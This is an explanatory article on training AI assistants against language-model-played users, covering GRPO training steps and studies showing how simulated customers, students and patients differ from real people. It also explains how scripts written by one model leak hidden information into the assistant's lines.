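# Risks of training a language model on conversations with users it plays itself

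## How a model is trained on conversations with a simulated user

A large language model is a program that continues text. An assistant, such as a chatbot or a customer-service agent, is a language model that developers have trained further to answer people and act on their requests. Part of this further training can consist of conversations, and developers increasingly use a language model, sometimes a copy of the assistant itself, to write the user's messages. The user's role in such a conversation is called the *simulated user*, and the model that plays it is the *user simulator*. Training in which copies of one model play both roles is called *self-play*, a term best known from programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves.

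The practice is now common. *UserRL* (2025) offers developers eight ready-made environments for training agents against users played by a language model. NVIDIA trained the open model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) partly on 279,116 simulated customer-service conversations. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), Jiang, Shi and colleagues from Microsoft and three universities had a single model play every participant in a conversation and trained it on all the parts.

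### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a number called the *reward* measures how well the attempt went, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-reward attempts more likely. Here each attempt is a complete conversation generated for training, called a *rollout*. The *policy* is the model whose weights change, in this case the assistant.

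Suppose a customer wants a refund for a kettle that arrived cracked, but does not give the order number at first. This case follows the pattern of tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes each task as a combination of an instruction stating the customer's goal and constraints, a database of the shop's records, and policies the agent must follow.

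The training program draws this task from its stock and writes the goal into the simulator's prompt, the text that instructs the model. According to Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, such prompts typically specify a goal and a manner of behaving, such as being concise. The simulator's prompt here describes the cracked kettle, gives the order number and perhaps includes an instruction not to volunteer details. The assistant's prompt contains the refund policy and a list of tools for looking up and changing orders, but doesn't mention the kettle. Each side has information the other lacks, as at a real help desk. This is called *information asymmetry*. Goals can also be taken from real conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, had a language model summarise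 what real people wanted in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots.

Then the two sides alternate. The simulated user complains about the kettle and asks for the money back. The assistant may ask for the order number, or search the database by name, or recite the refund policy, and the simulator writes its next message in response to whichever of these it gets. Write *z* for the hidden goal, *u* for the user's messages, *a* for the assistant's, and *oₜ* for everything in the conversation up to and including the user's message number *t*. Each new message is a random draw:

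*aₜ* ~ π( · | *oₜ* )

*uₜ₊₁* ~ S( · | *z*, *oₜ*, *aₜ* )

The assistant π has only the visible conversation, while the simulator S also has the goal. The conversation ends when the simulator produces a closing marker or the conversation reaches a turn limit. Suh and colleagues set the limit at five exchanges, which covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat.

The next step is to score the conversation. For the refund, a simple program can compare the final state of the database with the expected one and return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A request for help with a short story has no such check. For open-ended tasks, Suh and colleagues had two judge models rate the whole conversation from 0 to 10 and averaged the ratings. The judges could read the hidden goal, so they could tell whether the assistant had dealt with what the user actually wanted. The simulated user can also do the scoring.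 *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tries both an outside judge and the simulator's own ratings, with a reward at every turn.

The last part of the step changes the weights. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the same task several times and compares the results. Suppose the assistant handles the kettle request four times. In one conversation it asks for the order number and refunds the right order; in the other three it guesses an order, argues about the policy, or runs out of turns. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean μ of 0.25 and a standard deviation σ of 0.43. Each conversation gets an *advantage*, (R − μ)/σ, which is about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The update makes the assistant's words in the successful conversation more probable and its words in the others less probable. It leaves out the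 simulated user's words, which the assistant did not write.

If all four attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the task. A simulated user who gives the order number in the opening message may therefore deprive the assistant of practice in asking for it. The whole conversation also gets a single advantage, so the greeting in the successful rollout receives as much credit as the question about the order number.

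In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on retail and booking tasks, with a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, playing the customer. In some conditions, they hid each sentence of the customer's replies from the agent with a probability of 40%. Hiding sentences at test time cut the larger retail agent's success rate from 53.9% to 41.2%. Training with sentences hidden in the same way did not recover the loss, and that agent reached 39.2%. On the booking tasks, warning agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask about five times as often after a gap, but their success rate barely changed. The smaller booking agent's success rate with the incomplete customer rose from 72.0% to 76.8% when the agent wrote down what the task still lacked and the training algorithm compared turns from similar situations. That agent had also begun with a short phase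 of imitation that the plain GRPO agent skipped, so the finer credit from comparing turns may not explain the whole gain. No real customers took part in these tests.

### The user as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning separates the model that acts from the environment that responds. The environment includes the shop's database and the customer. When the assistant asks for the order number, the customer might give a valid number, give a wrong one, send a photograph of the box or angrily refuse, and each reply puts the assistant in a different situation. Suh and colleagues therefore treat the user as the environment's *transition function*, the rule that assigns a probability to every possible next situation given the present one and the action taken. The assistant practices only in the situations that the simulator's replies lead to. If the simulated customer always has the order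 number, the assistant never learns what to do for someone who has deleted the confirmation email.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats user simulation as a training paradigm separate from the simulation of tools and websites, because users behave partly at random, have preferences and leave things unsaid. A database or a web page, by contrast, follows fixed rules, and a developer can often copy it exactly.

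*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that treating the other party as part of the environment is exact while that party's behaviour stays fixed, but fails once both parties learn. If the simulator's weights also change during training, the same question about the order number starts to get different replies from one week to the next, and stored conversations no longer reflect how the simulator behaves.

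### Who plays the user

A *frozen simulator* is one whose weights do not change while the assistant trains. *Co-training* updates the assistant and the simulator in the same training run. The table lists the main arrangements, though mixed forms exist.

| Arrangement | Whose prompt contains the hidden goal | Whose words the training uses as targets | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes the whole script; the assistant imitates it later | The scriptwriter's, so the goal can also influence the assistant's lines | Usually the assistant's | None during imitation; a judge model may select the scripts |
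| The same weights play both roles under two prompts | The user role's | The assistant's, or both roles' | A task check or a judge, sometimes with a score for each role |
| A frozen copy of the assistant plays the user | The copy's | The assistant's | A task check, a judge or the copy itself |
| A separate frozen model plays the user | The simulator's, and often the judge's | The assistant's | A task check, a judge or the simulator |
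| A separate model plays the user and is co-trained | The simulator's | Both sides', each for its own model | Usually a separate reward for each side |

In one pipeline in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*, a language model plays the user, the assistant and the software tools as separate roles, not in a single pass. Another pipeline, for customer service, divides the work among several models. It generates shop policies and customers, runs 16 conversations for each scenario and has a judge model grade them. The training set includes only successful conversations from scenarios with both successes and failures. The assistant then learns to imitate these finished conversations through supervised fine-tuning, so no user, real or simulated, responds to its own mistakes during this training.

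When all participants share one set of weights, the same model writes each message and the reply to it. Jiang and colleagues gave each participant a persona, a goal and a secret, for example as the buyer or seller of a car, and used every participant's turns to update the shared weights. GPT-5 scored each participant at the end. The trained model then outscored its untrained version in 100 conversations between the two, but GPT-5 was again the judge and no people took part, so the result partly measures how well the training suited that judge. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) also trains one model in two roles, writing questions and answering them, and adds the two roles' training losses together before each update.

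Most current work uses a separate frozen model to play the user. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), a frozen DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the customer, and only the agent's weights change. Developers usually instruct an ordinary assistant model to act as a user, which makes it a *prompted simulator*. They can also fine-tune a model on real users' messages to make a *human-trained simulator*. Suh and colleagues compared the two kinds in a study with 283 people. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a human-trained simulator at Meta.

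Training the assistant and the simulated user together is rarer. *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) trains an agent that suggests items together with an agent that plays the person accepting or rejecting them. In *EAU* (2026), another agent reads the training records and revises the user simulator's program and settings as the assistant improves, so the simulator can change without having to be a learning model itself.

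### Why developers simulate users

Reinforcement learning requires many conversations. The assistant must attempt each task several times, and each update changes the model slightly, which makes its old attempts out of date. Phan and colleagues point out that human conversations are costly to collect and hard to reproduce or scale. Collecting demonstrations for the assistant to imitate is also expensive when tasks are long, and Lin and Tomlin call it prohibitively so for week-long jobs.

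Developers can train an assistant on logs of real conversations, one reply at a time. But a log contains only the user's answers to the original assistant, so it doesn't show how the user would have answered a different question from the new one. Scoring each reply on its own also undervalues such questions. Asking a customer for an order number doesn't issue a refund, but it can help the assistant issue the right one two turns later. With a simulated user, the conversation can continue long enough to show whether the question helped. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, for example, scores a reply by how simulated continuations of the conversation turn out.

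Simulating the user also protects real people from the mistakes of a half-trained assistant, which will refund the wrong order and, in other settings, may give dangerous advice.

### Why self-play works in Go and carries no guarantee in conversation

The success of self-play in board games makes it tempting to expect the same from conversation. Go is a *two-player zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every such finite game has a value *v* and a minimax strategy π\* that secures at least that value on average against any opponent σ:

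payoff(π\*, σ) ≥ *v* for every σ

In a balanced game, a player who follows π\* does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. Self-play can reach this strategy because the opposing copy exploits each weakness, and training keeps exposing weaknesses while any remain. A human opponent may play in ways that never came up in training, but this cannot push the average result below *v*.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits its convergence result for plain self-play to zero-sum games with perfect information, where both players see the whole position. A single network playing itself can cycle through strategies without settling on one when the best strategy is a random mixture, as in rock-paper-scissors. Garrido-Merchán notes that in such cases the average of its strategies over training converges but the latest version does not, and that the evidence for the large networks used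 in Go is practical success rather than a convergence theorem.

In cooperative tasks, a perfect score doesn't show that a model can work with a new partner. Suppose a customer and an assistant can identify an order by its full number or by its last four digits, and both receive 1 if they use the same form and 0 otherwise. One training run settles on full numbers and another on the last four digits, and both earn a perfect score. But if the assistant from one run is paired with the customer from the other, the score is 0. Each pair has learned a *convention*, a shared way of speaking or acting that works only because both sides expect it. Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends cross-play for cooperative tasks, which pairs partners from separate runs.

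*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) argues that even with infinite compute, self-play does not guarantee that an agent will cooperate well with people, because there may be endlessly many workable conventions and people use only a few. For example, two agents that invent a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. The paper also cites DORA, an earlier agent for the board game Diplomacy that learned without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full seven-player game, where players must both compete and cooperate, it did well among copies of itself but poorly with other partners.

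A language model learns English from human text before self-play begins, so it is unlikely to start with a private language. Lin and Tomlin acknowledge that language models start with much stronger priors about human behaviour than earlier game-playing agents did. But the theorem for zero-sum games still does not apply, because a refund conversation is not zero-sum. The customer and the shop both want to find the right order, though they may disagree about whether the policy allows a refund. If the simulated customer can cope with the assistant, the database check gives the assistant no reward for coping with the way real people talk.

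To push agents to play Diplomacy more like humans, Bakhtin and colleagues subtracted a penalty, λ · D(π ‖ τ), from each player's payoff. Here τ is a model that imitates human players, D measures how far the agent's strategy π departs from it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two agents trained this way scored higher on average than every other participant who had played more than two games. Players in that version of Diplomacy cannot send messages, so the agents had to fit in only with human moves, not with human speech.

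## How users played by a model differ from real users

The usual user simulator is an assistant model prompted to act as a user. Assistant training favours clear, complete and agreeable answers, and the model keeps these habits when it plays a user. A real customer with a cracked kettle may type three words and wait, whereas an assistant model playing that customer tends to greet the agent, describe the damage in full sentences, supply the order number and say thank you. In *ConvApparel*, a summary of research at Google, Meshi and Goldman (2026) call it unsurprising that models trained to be helpful do badly as "imperfect, easily frustrated human users".

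### Assistant habits in the user's role

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Flipping the Dialogue* by training a model as a user from the start. They took 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise what each person wanted, leaving out the details. They then trained two small Llama models, the larger of which is UserLM-8b, to write the human side. Each model was trained to produce the person's first message from the summary, then each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and finally a marker where the person stopped replying.

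To see how well a model predicts real users, the researchers computed its *perplexity* on the *N* tokens (word pieces) that people had written:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₍<ᵢ₎) )

A perplexity of 7 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens. On chats from outside the training data, UserLM-8b scored 7.42. The assistant version of Llama of the same size scored 36.29, even with a prompt to write briefly, spread its request over several messages and make the occasional typo. Fine-tuning the base model, which had only been trained to continue text, produced a better simulated user than fine-tuning the assistant version.

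Naous and colleagues also report that better assistants made worse users. The 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant predicted real users less well than the 1-billion one, and GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six tests of user behaviour. This evidence covers two model families, and newer results only partly support it. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved more like real users than their smaller versions did, but in the Llama family the smaller model was closer. In a preliminary test in the same paper, a small Qwen base model behaved more like real people on writing tasks than its post-trained version did. Assistant training explains that result better than model size does.

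*User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, by Lin and Tomlin, lists five failings of simulated users and illustrates them with example conversations rather than measurements. Simulated users know too much. A model playing a beginner in linear algebra understands any explanation at once and will go on to prove a graduate-level theorem. They also remember too much. A model can take in all of a 10,000-line code change, which is more than a human reviewer can hold in mind. And they comply too readily. A simulated patient volunteers its age and symptoms, whereas real patients withhold some facts and recall others only when the doctor asks the right question.

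The other two failings concern beliefs and wants. Many models kept answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, although they could correctly explain how to compare decimals in another context. When a model's beliefs are this inconsistent, it is hard to say what should change the mind of a user it simulates. Simulated users also lack the wants of real ones. A simulated shopper told to find the best entry-level espresso machine accepts the first reasonable suggestion, because nothing in its prompt gives it a reason to refuse. A real buyer imagines scrubbing the machine every week and looks at a second and a third. Lin and Tomlin doubt that instructions such as "don't say X unless asked" can fix all this. Using a weaker model would not fix it either, because its limitations differ from those of people.

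### How simulated customers talk

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how simulated users differ from people. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench, the customer-service test, and covered all 165 airline and retail tasks three times. They then had 31 simulators play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, and neither its weights nor the simulators' changed. The paper compares the two groups on four behavioural dimensions, and the table gives one or two examples from each.

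| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Turns with a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, emails and similar identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
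| Reaction to errors | Turns that switch to a different request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

One retail task shows how these habits combine. The customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if available, the order number. The human customer answers "Daiki Johnson 80273", gets an authentication error, tries again with a username, and later admits to being unsure which order it was, taking eight turns in all. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gives the name and postcode in a full sentence, says immediately that it doesn't remember the order number, and finishes in three turns, thanking the agent at the end.

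To turn such differences into a score, the researchers compared the simulator's value *M* on each measure with the human value *H*:

score = 100 × 2 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

A simulator scores 100 on a measure when its value is identical to that of real users. When GPT-4o played the user, 49.0% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of about 48. Very short turns made up 1.0% of its total, which gives a score of about 7. An overall index averages the scores for the four dimensions with scores for how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. On this index, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

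These measures use crude word lists that count an angry or accusing word anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The participants were also acting out someone else's problem, and the study kept only conversations in which a GPT-5 judge rated their acting as good. That filter could have removed some of the least cooperative people, in which case the true gap would be wider.

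Message length differs in other settings as well. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine different assistants on maths problems or documents. People averaged 15.5 words per message to the maths tutor, while GPT-4o, instructed to play the student and to think before each message, averaged 89.5. In the document conversations, people averaged 32.6 words and GPT-4o averaged 123.9.

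Mehri and colleagues avoided role-play altogether by starting from logs of people who had their own reasons for using a chatbot. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations, gave each person's goal to a simulator, and let it talk to a fixed Qwen assistant. A language model then described how each user, real or simulated, made requests, responded, gave background and so on. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. This gives two distributions, *P* for real users and *Q* for simulated ones, and a measure of the distance between them, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

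JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), with *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions grows as the first assigns more probability to outcomes that are unlikely under the second. Between two sets of real users with similar coding goals, the divergence was 0.028. Between real users and the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 0.246, almost nine times as much. On writing tasks, the divergence was 0.020 between real users and 0.411 for the closest simulator, UserLM-8b, even though its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

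Mehri and colleagues also examined which behaviours accounted for the difference between real users and those played by Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding conversations. The model reproduced much of the collaborative problem-solving, such as asking for an alternative, rejecting a proposal or pointing out an error. It did not reproduce terse messages, blunt orders and purely transactional exchanges. It also added greetings, farewells and lavish thanks, a friendliness that real programmers seldom show.

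Using several simulators helps only if they differ from one another. Nearly a third of the simulator pairs in the study behaved much alike, especially pairs from the same family. Drawing each conversation at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on coding to 0.226, a modest gain. Mixing Claude Haiku 4.5 with a Gemma model that behaved similarly gave a worse match than the Gemma model alone.

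### How simulated users react to a bad assistant

A half-trained assistant makes many mistakes, so a simulator used in training needs to respond to mistakes as people would. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this. The researchers paid 897 participants to shop for clothes with a chatbot, producing 4,146 conversations. Without telling the participants, they sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad agent that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched the catalogue poorly. Afterwards, the participants reviewed their conversations and reported how they had felt at each turn. The average frustration score was 0.06 with the good agent and 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

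Three simulators based on Google's Gemini models then talked with both agents. The first was a prompted simulator, the second received three similar human conversations as examples at every turn, and the third was a human-trained simulator, fine-tuned on the participants' messages. For the test with the bad agent, the researchers gave the second and third simulators only conversations with the good agent to learn from. Both still showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The prompted simulator largely stayed polite and patient, even though its prompt included an instruction to quit if it felt overly annoyed.

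None of the three simulators could pass for human. A detector that the researchers trained on real and simulated conversations told them apart with 99% accuracy, and a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words reached 92%. The human-trained simulator was harder to detect than the prompted one. A detector trained only on the prompted simulator's conversations recognised just 4% of the human-trained simulator's as artificial, while a detector trained only on the human-trained simulator's conversations recognised 96% of the prompted simulator's.

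A detector can rely on features that may not matter to an assistant, such as flawless grammar. Simulated users' lack of frustration probably matters more, because a simulated customer who stays patient through any number of wrong suggestions gives an assistant more chances to recover than a real customer would. Meshi and colleagues did not train an assistant with any of these simulators, so their work does not show how realistic a simulated user has to be.

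### What makes a simulated user easy

An *easy user* is a simulated user with whom an agent succeeds more often than it does with people on the same tasks. In the τ-bench experiment, the GPT-5.2 agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The researchers call this "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who supply all the information early, cooperate through the agent's errors and never get really frustrated. They did not remove these habits one at a time, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

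Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents did better with simulated users than with these people on moderately difficult tasks, and worse on hard ones. The success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulators represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately, so an assistant that does well in simulation may still serve these customers badly.

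The Carnegie Mellon researchers therefore also compared success rates within groups of tasks of similar difficulty:

error = Σ_b (*n_b* / *N*) · | *p*_sim(*b*) − *p*_human(*b*) |

Here *n_b* is the number of tasks in difficulty group *b*, *N* is the total, and the two *p*'s are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The error between groups of people was 0.081. It was nearly as low, at 0.096, with GPT-4o as the customer, although GPT-4o's communication style was among the least human in the study. GPT-5.1 wrote somewhat more like a person, but its error was 0.172. Politeness and long sentences alone therefore do not make a customer easy to serve, and a simulated customer can be realistically difficult even when its style is very unrealistic.

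Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users, including a more difficult one, UserLM-8b, with 65 maths and programming tasks. They ran ten conversations per task with UserLM-8b. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, 73.2% when GPT-4o-mini did, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b varied its pace and wording much more than the other two. It repeated required information in 54.3% of cases, compared with 9.4% for GPT-4o, and added its own demands in 43.8%, compared with 1.1%.

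The researchers read the 17-point fall as a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people. But no people attempted these tasks, so there is no human score to compare with either figure. UserLM-8b gave the assistant somewhat less of the information in the task, and some of its extra demands, such as a new name for a function, had no basis in the original problem. Part of the fall may come from UserLM-8b describing the task badly, in ways that people would not.

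A low score for the assistant does not by itself show that a simulated user is realistic. On τ-bench, all four simulators built specifically to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, lowered the agent's success rate below the 63.6% it achieved with human customers. The Carnegie Mellon researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent, and its overall index was 62.0, against 71.2 for GPT-4o. Training on human chats seems to help most with tasks like the ones in those chats.

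### Simulated patients and real people

The largest of these comparisons concerns medical advice, where a misleading simulation could do real harm. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford recruited 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant received a scenario written by doctors, such as a student's sudden severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine.

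Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without a chatbot. These participants chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the group without a chatbot.

People left out information when describing their problems to the models, and they missed information in the models' replies. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the person's first message described only part of the problem. Someone with gallstones, for instance, never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer. The models typically offered a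 couple of possibilities, most of them wrong, and people were poor at choosing among them.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing every patient. They instructed it to use lay language and told it that it had no medical knowledge. It spoke to each of the three assistants ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations. When the assistant was also GPT-4o, one model again played both sides. No model was trained on the conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, well above the human results. They also varied far less than the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

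A simulation with inflated scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers tested this by fitting a line that predicted human accuracy on each scenario from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point in the simulation went with an extra point among people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For the choice of care, the slopes were 0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01 ± 0.34, −0.17 ± 0.29 and −0.01 ± 0.51. The uncertainty is large because there were only ten scenarios per assistant, but a developer using these simulated patients to find dangerous scenarios would have learned little about where people would choose the wrong care and nothing about where they would fail to name the right conditions.

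Bean and colleagues collected the human data in 2024, and all the models have since been superseded. A newer model might well play a more convincing patient, but the human behaviour is hard to imitate. The simulated patient would have to leave out the location of a pain that its own prompt describes, and then fail to pick the right answer from the assistant's list.

### Where simulated users agree with people

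Developers also use models to judge conversations, and the accuracy of these judgments also depends on the question asked. Human customers filled in a survey after each τ-bench conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. It overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%, but was slightly too strict about whether the task was done. The benchmark's own database check was no better at predicting the customers' opinions. Of the conversations that failed the check, customers considered 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful.

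Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable, because the text of a conversation apparently doesn't reveal much about how the user felt. In the clothes-shopping study, a model's estimates of the shoppers' satisfaction correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own reports (0.165, where 1 is perfect agreement). Estimates by human outsiders who read the same conversations did about as badly (0.155), but agreed much better with the model's estimates (0.579).

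The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from Dou and colleagues, who tested whether a simulation can rank assistants as people do. GPT-4o played the users and, under a separate prompt, rated the assistants. It was not being used to train any of these assistants. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of 27 combinations of assistant and type of task, then compared the resulting ranking with the human one. With a basic prompt, the simulator achieved a rank correlation of 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for documents. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the researchers added a profile of each user, with details such as message length, how the person gave feedback and, for documents, what the person wanted in the text.

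GPT-4o reached 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents when it rated the original human conversations, so using simulated students reduced accuracy only slightly on tutoring. The simulated students' messages also shrank to 23.5 words, much closer to the human 15.5. A simulated tutoring conversation cost 9 cents, against $5.33 for a real one. A simulator of this kind is a reasonable first filter for a developer who wants to know which of several assistants people will prefer.

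However, ranking finished assistants demands less of a simulator than training an assistant does. A simulator that overstates every assistant's performance equally still ranks them correctly. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce. GPT-4o extracted each student's behavior from their messages to the tutor, so a profile could be made only after a real student had had the conversation.

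General instructions to behave like a person have worked less well. In a test on 50 tasks, the Carnegie Mellon researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real users on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for real users, and signs of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

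## What goes wrong when one model supplies both sides

An unrealistic customer is a problem no matter who plays it, but other failures arise because the same model writes both sides of the conversation. These failures appear before any training on the conversations. A model that writes both parts can have the shop assistant use information that the customer hasn't shared. Two copies of a model with separate prompts still tend to make the same guesses, so one copy may understand the other's vague phrase without asking what it means. A copy playing the customer can also slip into the shop assistant's role, which is the one its training prepared it for.

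### Scripts written with both sides' secrets

The simplest way to produce a training conversation is to ask a model for the whole script. For the cracked kettle, the prompt would contain the customer's complaint, the order number and the refund policy. The model writes an opening complaint, and in the next line the assistant apologises, cites order 48213 and issues the refund, even though the customer never gave it the number. The database ends up correct, so a filter that selects successful conversations will keep this one.

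An assistant that imitates such scripts doesn't have the information the scriptwriter had. As before, write *z* for the hidden goal and *oₜ* for the visible conversation. The scriptwriter *q* chooses the assistant's line *a* using both, while the assistant π must produce it from *oₜ* alone. The closest imitation is an average over all the goals that fit the conversation so far:

π(*a* | *oₜ*) = Σ_z *p*(*z* | *oₜ*) · *q*(*a* | *z*, *oₜ*)

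If the scriptwriter never has the assistant ask for the order number, the question has a probability of zero for every *z*, so its average probability is also zero. The trained assistant instead makes up a plausible number. Training on more scripts of the same kind makes the imitation more exact but doesn't add the question. In practice, an assistant may still ask because of its earlier training, but training on these scripts doesn't teach it to.

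Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared scripts with conversations between separately prompted agents. They used Sotopia, a collection of 90 social situations in which two characters have private goals and secrets. In script mode, one model had both characters' information and wrote the whole exchange. In agents mode, two instances of the model took turns, each with only its own character's information. A third mode, called mind readers, also used two instances but gave each the other's goals and secrets. The researchers ran 450 simulations per model in each mode, and GPT-4 scored the characters from 0 to 10 on how well they achieved their goals.

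| Mode | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mind readers, shared information | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Script, one author | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Agents, after fine-tuning on scripts | 7.93 | not tested |

Comparing the mind readers with the agents and the script separates the effect of shared information from the effect of a single author. Shared information accounts for almost the whole gap between agents and script for Mixtral, but only about a third of it for GPT-3.5. Mind readers did about as well as scripts when two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common, but significantly worse when a buyer and a seller haggled. A scriptwriter can make both characters agree on a price, while mind readers can refuse the other side's price even if they know it.

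Human judges also found the scripts more natural than the agents' wordy exchanges. A developer choosing training data by reading samples might therefore prefer the scripts, even though the speakers in them use information they couldn't have.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn from the scripts. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,252 of them for new situations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to produce each character's lines from that character's information alone. In agents mode, its overall score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the script score, and its conversations became about as natural as the scripts. But it barely improved at finding a common friend. When the characters haggled, they reached a deal in 94% of scripts, 30% of conversations between the original agents, and 93% of conversations after fine-tuning. That increase probably reflects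 a readiness to agree more than any skill at bargaining.

In one script of a party conversation, a guest with five friends on his list makes small talk and then asks, "do you know Jacob?" Jacob is the only one of the five who is also on the other guest's list. On a scale where 0 is the start of the conversation and 1 is the end, scripts first mentioned the common friend at 0.13 on average, compared with 0.39 for agents. The fine-tuned model copied the scripts' way of asking. It asked about Chris, described his hobby and employer, and then moved on to Demetrius, but the other guest knew neither of them. The averaging formula predicts this, because a model that asks with the same confidence but can't see the other guest's list is guessing. In the example where the original agents succeeded, one of them had read out its whole list, against instructions.

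Both models in this experiment date from 2023, so the scores are out of date. The closest later comparison, *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4o and situations adapted from Sotopia. Each agent first inferred its partner's beliefs, wishes, intentions and emotions, then drafted several replies and chose among them using three scores. With only their own private information, these agents scored higher than script mode on some measures of dialogue quality. This suggests that stronger agents can narrow the difference in quality, but it doesn't replicate the earlier experiment, because these agents had a good deal of help that plain agents lack and nobody fine-tuned a model on the scripts. A stronger scriptwriter might also be better at writing a character who doesn't know something, but it would still have to invent that ignorance in every line, whereas an agent with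 a separate prompt actually lacks the information.

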